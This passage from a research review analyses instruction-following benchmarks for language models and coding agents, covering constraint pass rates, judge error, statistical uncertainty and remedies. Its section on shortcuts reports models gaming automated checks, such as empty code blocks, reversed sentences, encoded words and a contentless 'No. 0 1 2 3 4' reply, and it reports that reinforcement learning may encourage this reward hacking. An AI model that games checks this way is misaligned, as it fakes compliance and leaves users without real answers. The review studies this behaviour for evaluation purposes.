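*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks, nearly all with a single user message. Tasks average 32.7 checks each, which cover the user's message, policy files, tool descriptions and other sources of instructions. The models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of individual checks, but they passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks.

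*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 older models on 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, not all of them for coding. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the model replies to each only once. OpenAI's o1-mini met the most constraints (59.8%), while QwQ-32B most often met every constraint in an instruction (27.2%).

| Benchmark and model | Average constraints per turn or task | Constraints met | Every constraint met | Power rule |
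|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAC-IFBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.0 | 78.6% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.7 | 85.6% | 28.1% | 0.6% |
| AgentIF, o1-mini | 11.9 | 59.8% | 26.9% | 0.2% |

The power rule greatly underestimates how often models meet every constraint in OctoBench and AgentIF, partly because the tasks in each benchmark vary widely. Models got almost none of AgentIF's instructions over 6,000 words fully right, so the shorter ones must account for nearly all the successes. Both benchmarks also don't score conditional rules whose condition never came up, such as a rule about Markdown when the reply contains none, so they score fewer constraints than they list.

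Models struggled particularly with conditional rules in AgentIF. For example, o1-mini met 37.5% of them, but 59.8% of rules stated plainly. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had failed, removed the conditions and made the rules mandatory. In more than 30% of cases the model then succeeded, so it had probably misjudged whether the condition applied.

Huang and colleagues report no all-rules rate for Harness-IF. Each run has about 17 scored rules, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, met 85.9% of them. By the power rule, it would meet every rule in around 7% of runs. The true figure is probably higher, judging by the other three benchmarks.

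In OctoBench, most models were less likely to pass every check when the agent had taken more steps, though Opus 4.5 held up well. Ding and colleagues suggest "context fatigue" as the cause. But agents also take more steps when a task is harder or when they have to correct their own mistakes, so long runs may be a result of the agent's difficulties rather than their cause.

### Policy files and user messages

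In MTAC-IFBench, compliance with policy-file rules declined less over a project than compliance with constraints from user messages. The policy-file rules are the oldest in force, so a constraint's age can't be the main reason for the decline. Wen and colleagues suspect that replaced constraints give agents more trouble than added ones because the old version interferes. The project's existing files may also still follow the old rule, so the agent has more to change.

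Policy-file rules and user constraints differ in content as well as location. To test the effect of location separately, Wen and colleagues moved the policy-file rules in 30 projects to the system prompt or the user's first message. Agents usually followed the rules best when they were in the policy file, and about equally well in the other two places.

That result is a little surprising because, according to Anthropic's support site, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message right after the system prompt, which puts the rules in almost the same position as if they were in the user's first message. One possible explanation is that Claude Code rereads the file when the user runs /compact, which condenses the conversation. If it does the same whenever it condenses a long session, the policy file stays intact while an ordinary message may not. With only 30 projects, the result could also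 be due to chance.

An agent also has to read a policy file to follow it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects with rules for contributions made by AI. On their own, the agents opened the rules file in only 12 of 347 runs. Automatically loading the file solves this problem but doesn't guarantee compliance. Anthropic's documentation, for example, describes CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration".

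The evidence is mixed on whether models follow the policy file when another instruction contradicts it. Ding and colleagues wrote 32 extra tasks with deliberate conflicts. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, each of the eight models followed the user at least two thirds of the time. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, which tested nine older models on four pairs of conflicting rules, policy files ranked equally with user instructions. Both tests are small, and the outcome may depend on which rules conflict.

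### The effect of the agent software

Wen and colleagues also ran eight of their models in OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code. GLM-5.2 met 76.8% of constraints there instead of 80.4%, and its full-turn success fell from 12.7% to 6.7%. The power rule predicts a similar relative drop in full-turn success. With 13 constraints, losing 3.6 points on each one cuts the predicted rate nearly in half, from 5.9% to 3.2%.

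Some models' full-turn success barely changed or rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 6.4% to 5.9%, and Seed-2.0-Pro's rose from 2.6% to 4.3%. Scores also declined less during a project in OpenCode, which Wen and colleagues attribute to how it manages the conversation history. For GLM-5.2, though, the decline was smaller mostly because the model started lower. The share of constraints it met was five percentage points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code during the first two turns and two points lower during the last two.

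OctoBench's results also vary with the coding tool the model runs in. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28.4% of tasks in Claude Code, 20.0% in Kilo and 40.2% in Droid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in Claude Code, at 16.7%, compared with 4.4% in Kilo and 7.8% in Droid. But each model's overall average is so close to its Claude Code figure that most of the tasks must have run in Claude Code. The three tools probably didn't get the same tasks, so MTAC-IFBench is the better evidence that the tool itself makes a difference.

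### Software that works but breaks the rules

Most coding benchmarks test only whether the finished software works. MTAC-IFBench also tests this, by having a judge agent try out a list of about 16 functions per project after the last turn. Wen and colleagues published these results for six models, four of which appear below.

| Model | Constraints met | Turns with every constraint met | Functions working | Projects with every function working |
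|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 8.7% | 90.2% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.5% | 8.9% | 83.0% | 29.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.2% | 7.8% | 75.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 11.1% | 66.5% | 14.0% |

They conclude that it is harder to satisfy every constraint than every functional requirement. The strict scores of all six models support this, but single constraints aren't always harder to satisfy than single functions. Opus did better on single functions than on single constraints, while Gemini did slightly worse on single functions and still had a higher strict score for functions than for constraints. Gemini's functional failures must have been concentrated in some of its projects. Ten of its 100 projects didn't run at all, and a project that doesn't run probably fails most of its functions.

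The two strict scores also cover different parts of the work. The judge agent tests the functions once, when the project is complete, while full-turn success includes the early turns with few constraints. The gap would be wider if both scores covered only the end of each project. Testing the finished software would miss many broken rules, because a missing backup or an unwritten plan doesn't change how the program runs.

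## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Full-turn success rates compound the checker's errors as well as the model's. If the checker wrongly rejects one constraint in a reply that meets all of them, the whole turn counts as a failure. A checker that judges 90% of constraints correctly can therefore give a roughly accurate constraint satisfaction rate but a badly wrong full-turn score.

### A perfect model wouldn't score 100%

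To choose a judge for SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were each instructed to write two answers per pair, one that met the constraint and one that broke it. Four candidate judges then assessed whether each answer met its constraint. The last column below is the score a perfect model would get with three constraints if the judge's errors were independent.

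| Judge | Compliant answers accepted | Violations passed | Perfect model, three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 1.3% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B (chosen) | 88.3% | 0.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 87.9% | 1.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 84.9% | 1.7% | 61% |

Canaverde and colleagues chose GPT-oss-120B as the judge because it was nearly as accurate as GLM-4.7 and cheaper to run. A perfect model could score up to 88% if the judge's wrong rejections tend to fall in the same replies, but would score 65% if no two fall in the same reply.

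The true ceiling is probably higher than 69%. The researchers checked only some of the answers by hand, so some answers meant to meet their constraint may not have met it, and the judge would have been right to reject those. If 5% of the answers meant to comply did not, the judge accepted about 93% of those that did, and a perfect model would score 80%.

The opposite error, passing a violation, makes a model look better than it is. It was rare in this test, at 0.7%. A reply that breaks one of three constraints counts as a success only if the judge misses the violation and accepts the other two, which would happen about once in 180 such replies. But the test replies were written to break the rule. A model that slips after thirty turns might use one pronoun in a long answer, which is easier to overlook, so the error rate is probably higher in real conversations.

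### Can judge errors look like decay?

They can't if the error rates and the number of constraints both stay the same. Let *s* be the share of met constraints that the judge accepts, *f* the share of violations it passes, and *p* the true constraint satisfaction rate. The measured rate is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

If *p* doesn't change between turn 1 and turn 50, neither does *q*. If *p* falls, the judge's errors make the measured fall smaller than the real one, because *s* − *f* is less than 1. With GPT-oss-120B's rates, *s* − *f* is 0.876, so the average fall of 26 points that SEQUOR reports with one constraint would correspond to a true fall of about 30.

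When constraints accumulate, though, even a constant judge error rate makes measured full-turn success fall over the conversation. With this judge, a perfect model's score would drop from 88% with one active constraint to 69% with three. Some of the very steep decline in SEQUOR's accumulating conversations may therefore come from the judge. The versions with a fixed number of constraints don't have this problem.

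Judges' error rates could also change during a conversation. Later replies may contain more borderline cases, and SEQUOR's judge was validated only on single-turn answers. The judge is given only the reply and the constraint, so a long transcript can't directly affect its verdicts. Having people check those verdicts on a sample of replies from turn 1 and another from turn 50 would show whether its error rate changes.

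Solving the equation for *p* gives a way to correct a measured rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With the same error rates, a measured 70% becomes 79%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using these two error rates to correct scores and reporting intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test results and the human-labeled sample used to estimate the rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every model. If two models are nearly tied, a small bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

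The correction applies to single verdicts. Correcting full-turn success also requires knowing how often the judge's errors fall in the same reply.

### Three judges, one set of replies

Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same replies to ComplexIF's rubric tasks, which cover requirements such as tone and persona. The table shows the share of tasks in which each judge found that the reply met every requirement.

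| Tested model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

The judges' highest and lowest scores for the same model differed by an average of 7.1 points across all 14 models. The judges still ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Rubric scores from one judge are therefore useful for comparing models, but they shouldn't be compared with scores from another judge.

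On single requirements, the judges agreed far less than the raw figures suggest. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 93 to 95% of the items that needed a judge. But about 90% of items pass, so two judges who passed items at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, or moderate agreement.

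A small difference in strictness between judges can produce the large difference in scores. Tasks have 5.4 judged items on average. If verdicts were independent, a judge that accepted 2% fewer items would pass about 10% fewer tasks, which is roughly the relative difference between the most lenient judge's average of 68.1% and the strictest judge's 61.2%.

A judge may also favor its own replies. Xu and colleagues checked this for GPT-OSS 120B, which scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges scored it. The gap was at least as large for two unrelated weak models, so they found no clear sign of self-preference. They didn't report the same check for Claude Opus 4.6, but it can be calculated from their scores. Opus scored itself 8.3 points higher than the other judges did on average. The gap was 8.0 points for Sonnet 4.6 and averaged 4.8 points for the 11 models from other developers.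 This could be favoritism, or Claude models may write in a way that satisfies Opus's interpretation of the requirements, since Opus wrote the tasks and the rubrics.

Opus's first place doesn't depend on its own verdicts, because the other judges also ranked it first. But its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.0 points when Opus was the judge and 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 was.

Two recent benchmarks test how well judges assess single requirements. *RubricEval* (2026) has 3,486 cases with human-verified labels, and *MCJudgeBench* (2026) also tests whether verdicts stay the same after changes that shouldn't affect them. Tests like these are more relevant to full-turn success than tests of which of two replies a judge prefers.

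### What 92% agreement means over 13 constraints

Wen and colleagues had people check 400 of the constraint verdicts in MTAC-IFBench. They agreed with 92.1% of the scripts' verdicts and 92.4% of the judge agent's. The scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, were thus no more accurate than the judge. A faulty script may also fail every turn in which its constraint applies.

A perfect agent's score depends on how often the checker rejects constraints that the agent has met. If the checker did this 8% of the time, independently for each constraint, a perfect agent would get full marks in only about a third of turns with 13 constraints, the average number (0.92 to the 13th power is 34%). The actual rate may differ from 8%, because the 92% agreement rate covers all verdicts, including those on broken constraints, and the disagreements can go either way.

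The published figures limit what this rate could be. They include F1 scores, which measure accuracy separately for "met" and "not met" verdicts. These scores imply that the checkers and the people agreed that 269 constraints were met and 100 were not, and disagreed on 31.

| If the 31 disagreements were | Met constraints rejected | Perfect agent, 13 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong rejections | 10.3% | 24% |
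| Half wrong rejections | 5.4% | 48% |
| All wrong passes | 0% | 100% |

The validation is compatible with a perfect agent scoring anywhere from 24% to 100%. If it would score 100%, the checkers passed 24% of the violations, which would make the reported full-turn scores too high. Wen and colleagues could narrow this range by publishing how the 31 cases divide.

The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Two annotators also checked the list of functions that the finished software should have, and they initially agreed only 85% of the time. They resolved their differences by discussion.

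These errors are unlikely to explain MTAC-IFBench's main result. GLM-5.2 met 80.4% of constraints by the benchmark's count, and the highest possible rate of wrong rejections would raise this only to about 90%. With 13 constraints per turn, an agent that met 90% of them would still miss at least one in most turns. But a fully correct score of 12.7% could easily be several points too low.

### Constraints that a reply can't meet

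A model can also fail because a test requirement is impossible to meet. In SEQUOR, a constraint had to suit at least 70% of the tasks it was tried with. The rule "Extract in CSV format", for example, suits a list of ingredients better than a question about how to comfort a friend. Each set of three constraints likewise needed a successful answer in only 70% of tasks. The remaining tasks weren't necessarily impossible, since the answers came from fairly small models, but some turns may have no correct reply. Such turns would lower scores, but they shouldn't cause a decline over the conversation unless they tend to come late.

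ComplexIF avoids most impossible tasks by keeping only those that a strong model solved. After an update to the checking programs, the stored solutions to three tasks no longer passed, and Xu and colleagues counted these tasks as failures for every model. One constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, which is possible but extremely hard. Twelve models failed it in all 369 of their combined attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 4 of 31. Removing the 31 tasks with this constraint would raise scores by at most one point.

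The filter's larger effect comes from which model solves the tasks. Almost every model scored higher on tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved than on those GPT-5.4 had solved, by up to 12 points. ComplexIF's overall scores therefore depend on how many of its tasks each of the two had solved.

The conflict filter in Constraint Saturation Evaluation rejects about 32% of four-constraint combinations and about 98% of twelve-constraint combinations. The few twelve-constraint prompts that remain have unusually compatible constraints, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a user kept adding requirements.

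### Empty code blocks and other shortcuts

A program can only check what its author thought to specify, so a reply can pass without doing what the constraint intended. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports an audit of passing replies in which 82.4% of those that passed a constraint asking for code blocks contained empty blocks. The share was 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. On the rule about mirrored sentence lengths, 19.4% of the passes came from copying sentences in reverse order. In ten cases, a model got around a ban on repeated words by writing characters as codes.

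Vasileva argues that no single constraint drives her main results, which is reasonable with 36 types of constraint. The pass rates for code blocks are harder to trust, because most of the code-block replies would be useless to someone who wanted code.

She also reports that no reply met every constraint in any of her 444 impossible prompts, which is evidence that the programs don't pass replies at random. But in six other cases, a reply met two rules that she had treated as contradictory, one requiring sentences to get longer and the other requiring them to alternate between short and long. Each of these replies had only two sentences, so a short one followed by a longer one satisfied both rules.

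In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found a more serious gap. IFBench attaches program-checked constraints to ordinary requests but doesn't check whether a reply answers the request. One prompt asked for an explanation that contained exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. Three LLM judges gave this reply an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

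In a comparison of several leading models, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. All the models answered well without a constraint, so the weak answers weren't due to a lack of knowledge. Some loss of quality is unavoidable if a constraint is awkward enough, but having to use five numbers doesn't prevent a model from explaining something.

Training may encourage this behavior. The OLMo 3 models are available from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards them for passing such checks, among other tasks. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. A rise in full-turn success on program-checked constraints is therefore an improvement only if the answers haven't become worse. Benchmarks could test for this by also requiring the reply in every turn to answer the question.

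### Replies that run out of room

Models that reason before answering may use up their output limit before they finish the reply. In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, raising Claude 4.7 Opus's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second among the 15 models. Its score under the smaller limit had mostly reflected how much it wrote. A larger limit also helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate of full success first fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three, without help planning its answer.

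Sampling settings can have the same effect. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on and always picked the most likely token, the model got stuck in repetitive loops and hit its 32,768-token limit on 72.9% of the verifiable tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2.1%.

Most of the open-weight models in the main comparison ran with reasoning off, while the proprietary ones ran with it on. This affects the ranking. Qwen3.5 27B solved 22.2% of the verifiable tasks in the main comparison, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.5%, but it solved 37.6% in a separate run with reasoning on.

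ComplexIF counts an empty or truncated reply as a failure. This is fair from the user's point of view, since an empty reply is no help, but it mixes service problems with failures to follow instructions. Only 1.4% of replies to the verifiable tasks were empty, and nearly all of these came from proprietary models, whose providers sometimes block a prompt. Benchmarks for coding and long conversations should report empty and truncated replies separately, since a longer task gives a model more chances to reach a limit.

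### Ten versions of the same request

Users word their requests differently from benchmark prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* introduced IFEval++, which has ten related versions of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Some versions reword the request, some add a harmless extra instruction, and some change a detail of the task or constraint. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%, which was the smallest among 46 models. The largest was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B.

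These drops overstate the effect of rewording. Even if the wording had no effect, a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures clustered on the same requests. A fairer test would compare the ten versions with ten attempts at the original prompt.

Some versions are also harder to satisfy. One original requires a blog post of at least 400 words, while a related version requires around 450, which leaves much less room for error.

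A smaller experiment in the same study is better evidence of sensitivity to details. It used 48 prompts with word limits and varied only the number, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed, even though the second limit is looser.

The models' ranking changed too. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++. A difference of a few points between models on one set of wordings may therefore not hold on another.

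### Hundreds of turns, far fewer conversations

MTAC-IFBench has about 700 scored turns and 9,133 constraint verdicts per model, but they all come from 100 projects. If an agent misunderstands a project in turn 1, several later turns may fail for the same reason. Treating each turn as an independent sample makes the results look more precise than they are.

For groups of about *n* results each, with an average correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the margin of error grows by a factor of

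$$\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

GLM-5.2's constraint satisfaction rate of 80.4% has a margin of error of 0.8 points if the verdicts are independent. With 91 verdicts per project and a correlation of only 0.1 between verdicts in the same project, the margin grows to 2.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 78.6% is outside the first margin but inside the second. The correlation is a guess, because Wen and colleagues don't report it, but an increase of this size isn't unusual. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for standard errors that more than tripled when the calculation allowed for related results.

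A simple remedy is to resample whole conversations. A program draws conversations at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as in the original test, and then recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, the program should draw the same conversations for both and calculate the difference in scores each time. The resulting interval is usually narrower than one calculated by combining the models' separate margins of error, because an unusually hard conversation affects both models.

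Related tasks can cause the same problem when only the last reply is scored. ComplexIF's 1,471 rubric tasks come from 517 seed prompts, so the resampling should keep tasks from the same seed together.

Scores close to zero are hard to compare, however researchers calculate the confidence interval. In turns 9 and 10 of MTAC-IFBench, nine of the 11 models had no fully correct turns. With about 43 turns, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, which is higher than the best model's measured 2.6%. Constraint satisfaction rates on the same turns ranged from 49.7% to 76.2%, so the models clearly differed, but their full-turn success rates were too low to show the difference.

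### What a benchmark should report

The most useful addition would be a table of both rates by turn and by number of active constraints, with the number of conversations each rate is based on.

Each judge or checking program needs separate error rates for rejecting met constraints and for passing violations, not just an overall agreement rate. People should label replies from early and late turns and from several of the tested models. For some turns, they should label every constraint, to show whether the judge's or program's errors tend to occur in the same turn. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also recommends stating whether scores are raw or corrected and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.

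Those intervals should come from resampling conversations. Researchers should also publish the output limit, the reasoning settings, and the number of empty or truncated replies. They should publish the replies too, so that anyone can rescore them when a better judge becomes available or someone finds a fault in a check.

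## What raises the share of fully correct turns?

Models get more replies fully right when they reason before answering, when someone tells them which constraints they missed, and when developers train them on how well they meet constraints. Prompting them to plan the answer first made no clear difference. The table shows each effect in percentage points.

| Remedy | Constraint satisfaction rate | Full success | Tested over several turns? |
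|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Almost certainly up, not reported | Up 10 to 15 | Yes, last reply only |
| A prompt to plan first | No clear change | No clear change | No |
| A second pass to check and revise | Not reported | Up 0 to 11.5 | No |
| Best of five attempts | Not reported | Up 22 to 24 at most | No |
| Telling the model what it missed | Up about 10 | Up about 21 | Only as retries of one request |
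| Restating the constraints | Up 20 to 27 in models from 2024 | Not reported | Yes |
| Training with an all-or-nothing reward | Not reported | Up 6.7 | Yes, last reply only |
| Training with a checklist score | Up 1.8 | Up 3.9 | No |

The effects come from different tests and models, so their sizes can't rank the remedies.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out intermediate work before they reply, and developers can often turn off or limit this reasoning. Xu and colleagues compared these reasoning settings on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks.

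| Model | Reasoning | Tasks with every constraint met | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Off | 16.0% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | On | 28.0% | 5,300–6,100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 22.3% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | On | 37.6% | 5,300–6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low | 12.7% | 767 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medium | 16.5% | 1,217 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | High | 23.1% | 4,088 |

Reasoning helped more than size. The 9B model with reasoning did better than the 27B model without it, though its output was about eight times as long. More reasoning also brought diminishing returns. For GPT-OSS 120B, going from low to medium effort added 450 tokens per reply and almost 4 points, while going from medium to high added another 2,900 tokens and less than 7 points.

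Xu and colleagues report only full success for this experiment, but reasoning must have made the models better at single constraints too. Almost half of the tasks have just one constraint. If reasoning hadn't helped with those, Qwen3.5 27B's success on tasks with two or three constraints would have had to rise from about 16% to 44%. That isn't plausible, because the model scored only 30% on tasks with one constraint when reasoning was off.

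A second benchmark, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), suggests that reasoning helps less in conversations than with single requests. Human experts wrote its more than 1,600 test cases, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria for the final reply. A reply passes only if an LLM judge finds that it meets every criterion. The 736 multi-turn cases average 7.7 turns and 6.1 criteria.

| Model | Single requests: minimal → full reasoning | Conversations: minimal → full reasoning |
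|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 78.5% | 60.7% → 67.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% → 75.9% | 54.9% → 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.3% → 86.9% | 72.0% → 73.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% → 83.4% | 74.3% → 73.3% |

Extra reasoning raised scores by an average of 6.8 points for single requests and 3.6 for conversations. With 736 conversations, changes of one or two points could be noise, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may not have gained anything in conversations. Their minimal setting may still have allowed some reasoning, which would leave less to gain from adding more.

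### Why a prompt to plan changed nothing

Asking models to plan before writing didn't help in the single-reply tests of *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, though it should have if reasoning works by letting a model plan around its constraints. Vasileva tested Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with a planning instruction and with a control that had the same output limit but no such instruction. With one constraint, the fitted constraint satisfaction rate was 93.0% in the control and 90.2% with planning. With eight constraints, it was about 64% in both. GPT-5.5's rate of meeting every constraint first fell below 50% at seven constraints with the planning prompt and at eight without it.

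The models weren't ignoring the instruction. Two of them planned every time, and the third did so in 56% of its replies.

Raising the output limit helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. With each added constraint, it kept 73.0% of its constraint satisfaction rate under the original limit and 87.7% in the control, which had a higher limit and no planning prompt.

The two studies compared different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. With reasoning off, the Qwen models wrote about 700 tokens, which leaves little room for anything but the answer. In Vasileva's test, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro already wrote long reasoning before their answers, so the prompt mostly asked for what they were doing anyway.

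Planning is also only a small part of what a model can do by reasoning. A model can plan a reply of seven sentences, but to find and fix a sentence that is one word too long, it has to write a draft, count the words and revise. Checking doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. When Claude 4.7 Opus tried to write sentences with mirrored lengths, it counted 11 words in the second sentence, which needed 10, and set out to fix it, but that sentence had 9 words in the final answer.

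A larger output limit helps because fewer replies get cut off. This can't explain why reasoning improved results on ComplexIF, because the Qwen models had the same limit of 32,768 tokens with reasoning on and off. Testing the planning prompt on Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning off would show whether a plan helps a model that doesn't otherwise reason before answering.

### Checking again and trying again

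Vasileva also tested a second pass that asked the model to check and revise its own reply, without telling it whether it had missed a constraint. Full success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. With the second pass, GPT-5.5's full success first fell below 50% at eight constraints instead of seven.

Vasileva expected the largest gain for the least reliable model, since a second pass can correct replies that nearly met every constraint. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also left out the required answer tags in about a quarter of its replies in the main test, so some of its gain may have come from the second pass fixing its formatting. The comparison is also approximate, because some of the second attempts failed to produce a reply.

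Five attempts helped more. In this test, a prompt counts as solved if any of five replies meets every constraint. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

A model that succeeds a third of the time would then succeed at least once in 87% of cases, a gain of about 54 points. The gains that Vasileva calculated in this way, and the largest ones she observed, were:

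| Model | Expected gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53 points | 22 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 54 points | 22 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51 points | 24 points |

The models achieved a little over two-fifths of the expected gain. They kept failing the same prompts, even though nearly all of the five replies were worded differently.

A model that always solves 10 of 100 prompts, never solves 44, and solves the other 46 half the time would solve 33 in a single attempt and about 55 within five attempts. The 22-point gain comes entirely from the 46 prompts it solves half the time. Vasileva's finding that different constraints in one reply fail almost independently is consistent with this example, which concerns repeated attempts at one prompt.

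Giving Claude 4.6 Opus five attempts raised the number of constraints at which its full-success rate first fell below 50% from three to five. But users would see this gain only if something picked out the successful reply. A program can check for a word limit or a forbidden word, but checking tone or persona would require an LLM judge, which would wrongly reject some good replies. At the error rate measured for SEQUOR's judge, it would reject about 31% of replies that met all three of their constraints.

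### Telling the model what it missed

A checker that can pick the best reply can also give the model feedback on a bad one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this kind of feedback in Meeseeks, the benchmark introduced in *Ask, Fail, Repeat*. In one example, a user asks for a 400-word story that includes three keywords, and the model writes 410 words and leaves out "wolf". The benchmark lists the unmet requirements, explains why the reply failed them, and asks for a new answer to the original request. Each model gets up to three rounds.

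The test set has more than 700 requests in Chinese, without subjective requirements. The user never adds a constraint after the first message, so the load stays the same and the rounds are repeated attempts, not new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested 11 models and published these results in May 2025:

| Model | Every requirement met: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Requirement score, round 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
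| o3-mini, high effort | 58.3% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 83.0% → 90.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 48.2% | 61.3% | 69.7% | 79.9% → 88.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 35.9% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 74.4% → 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 45.3% | 53.1% | 69.5% → 80.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 64.7% → 72.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 37.5% | 51.9% | 58.2% | 73.0% → 82.7% |

The requirement score is close to a constraint satisfaction rate, but it averages results by skill type before combining them. Both measures rose, and full success rose about twice as much as the requirement score. The power rule would predict this larger gain, because fixing the last missed constraint turns a failed reply into a successful one.

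The second round of feedback helped less than the first. On average, the first round turned a net 23% of failed replies into successes, and the second did so for 13% of the remaining failures. Requests still unsolved after one correction are the harder ones, much like the prompts that models failed five times in a row.

Feedback can also partly make up for a lack of reasoning. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 12 points in round 1, but by less than 4 points in round 3. A developer who can check replies with a program may therefore get much of the benefit of reasoning by reporting errors back to the model, although every retry also takes time and tokens.

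Wang and colleagues didn't include a version in which the model tried again without being told what was wrong, so some of the gain may come from having another attempt. The feedback and the scores also come from the same evaluator, so a model could improve partly by adapting to its quirks. This effect is probably small, since the evaluator was 98.4% accurate when three human annotators checked it.

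Detailed feedback may matter more for difficult constraints. In the puzzle tests with solver-based repair, the system often told models only that an answer broke some earlier constraint, and the weakest model then fixed the answer 4% of the time.

Even if detailed feedback leads the model to correct its reply, the user has already received the faulty one, unless the developer's software checks replies before showing them. None of these results show whether a correction in turn 3 makes the model more likely to follow the same constraint in turn 12.

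### Restating the constraints

The simplest way to reduce the decay in a long conversation is to repeat the active constraints with each new message. MMMT-IF tested this in a controlled experiment with three models from 2024. Repeating all the instructions at the end of the input added 20 to 27 percentage points to the share that the models followed. That measure gives partial credit, so the effect on the share of fully correct turns is unknown.

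Newer models may gain less from repeated constraints in short conversations. In ComplexIF, models followed constraints from the opening message no less often than constraints from just before the final reply. If position matters so little within ten turns, repeating a constraint closer to the end shouldn't help much. This evidence is indirect because Xu and colleagues didn't repeat any constraints, and strong models had written the earlier replies.

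Repeating a constraint seems more likely to help over fifty turns. In SEQUOR, average accuracy returned to about its starting level whenever the user set a new constraint, even at turn 41. Repeating an old constraint might have a similar effect, or a smaller one because the transcript could already contain many replies that break it. A good test would run SEQUOR's single-constraint conversations twice, once with the user restating the constraint every ten turns and once without any restatement.

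The developer's software should keep the list of constraints if it can, since Llama 3.1 8B did worse when it had to write out the list itself. An outdated list could also do harm by bringing back a constraint the user has withdrawn. Coding agents already use policy files in a similar way for standing rules.

### Training on the share of constraints met, or only on complete success

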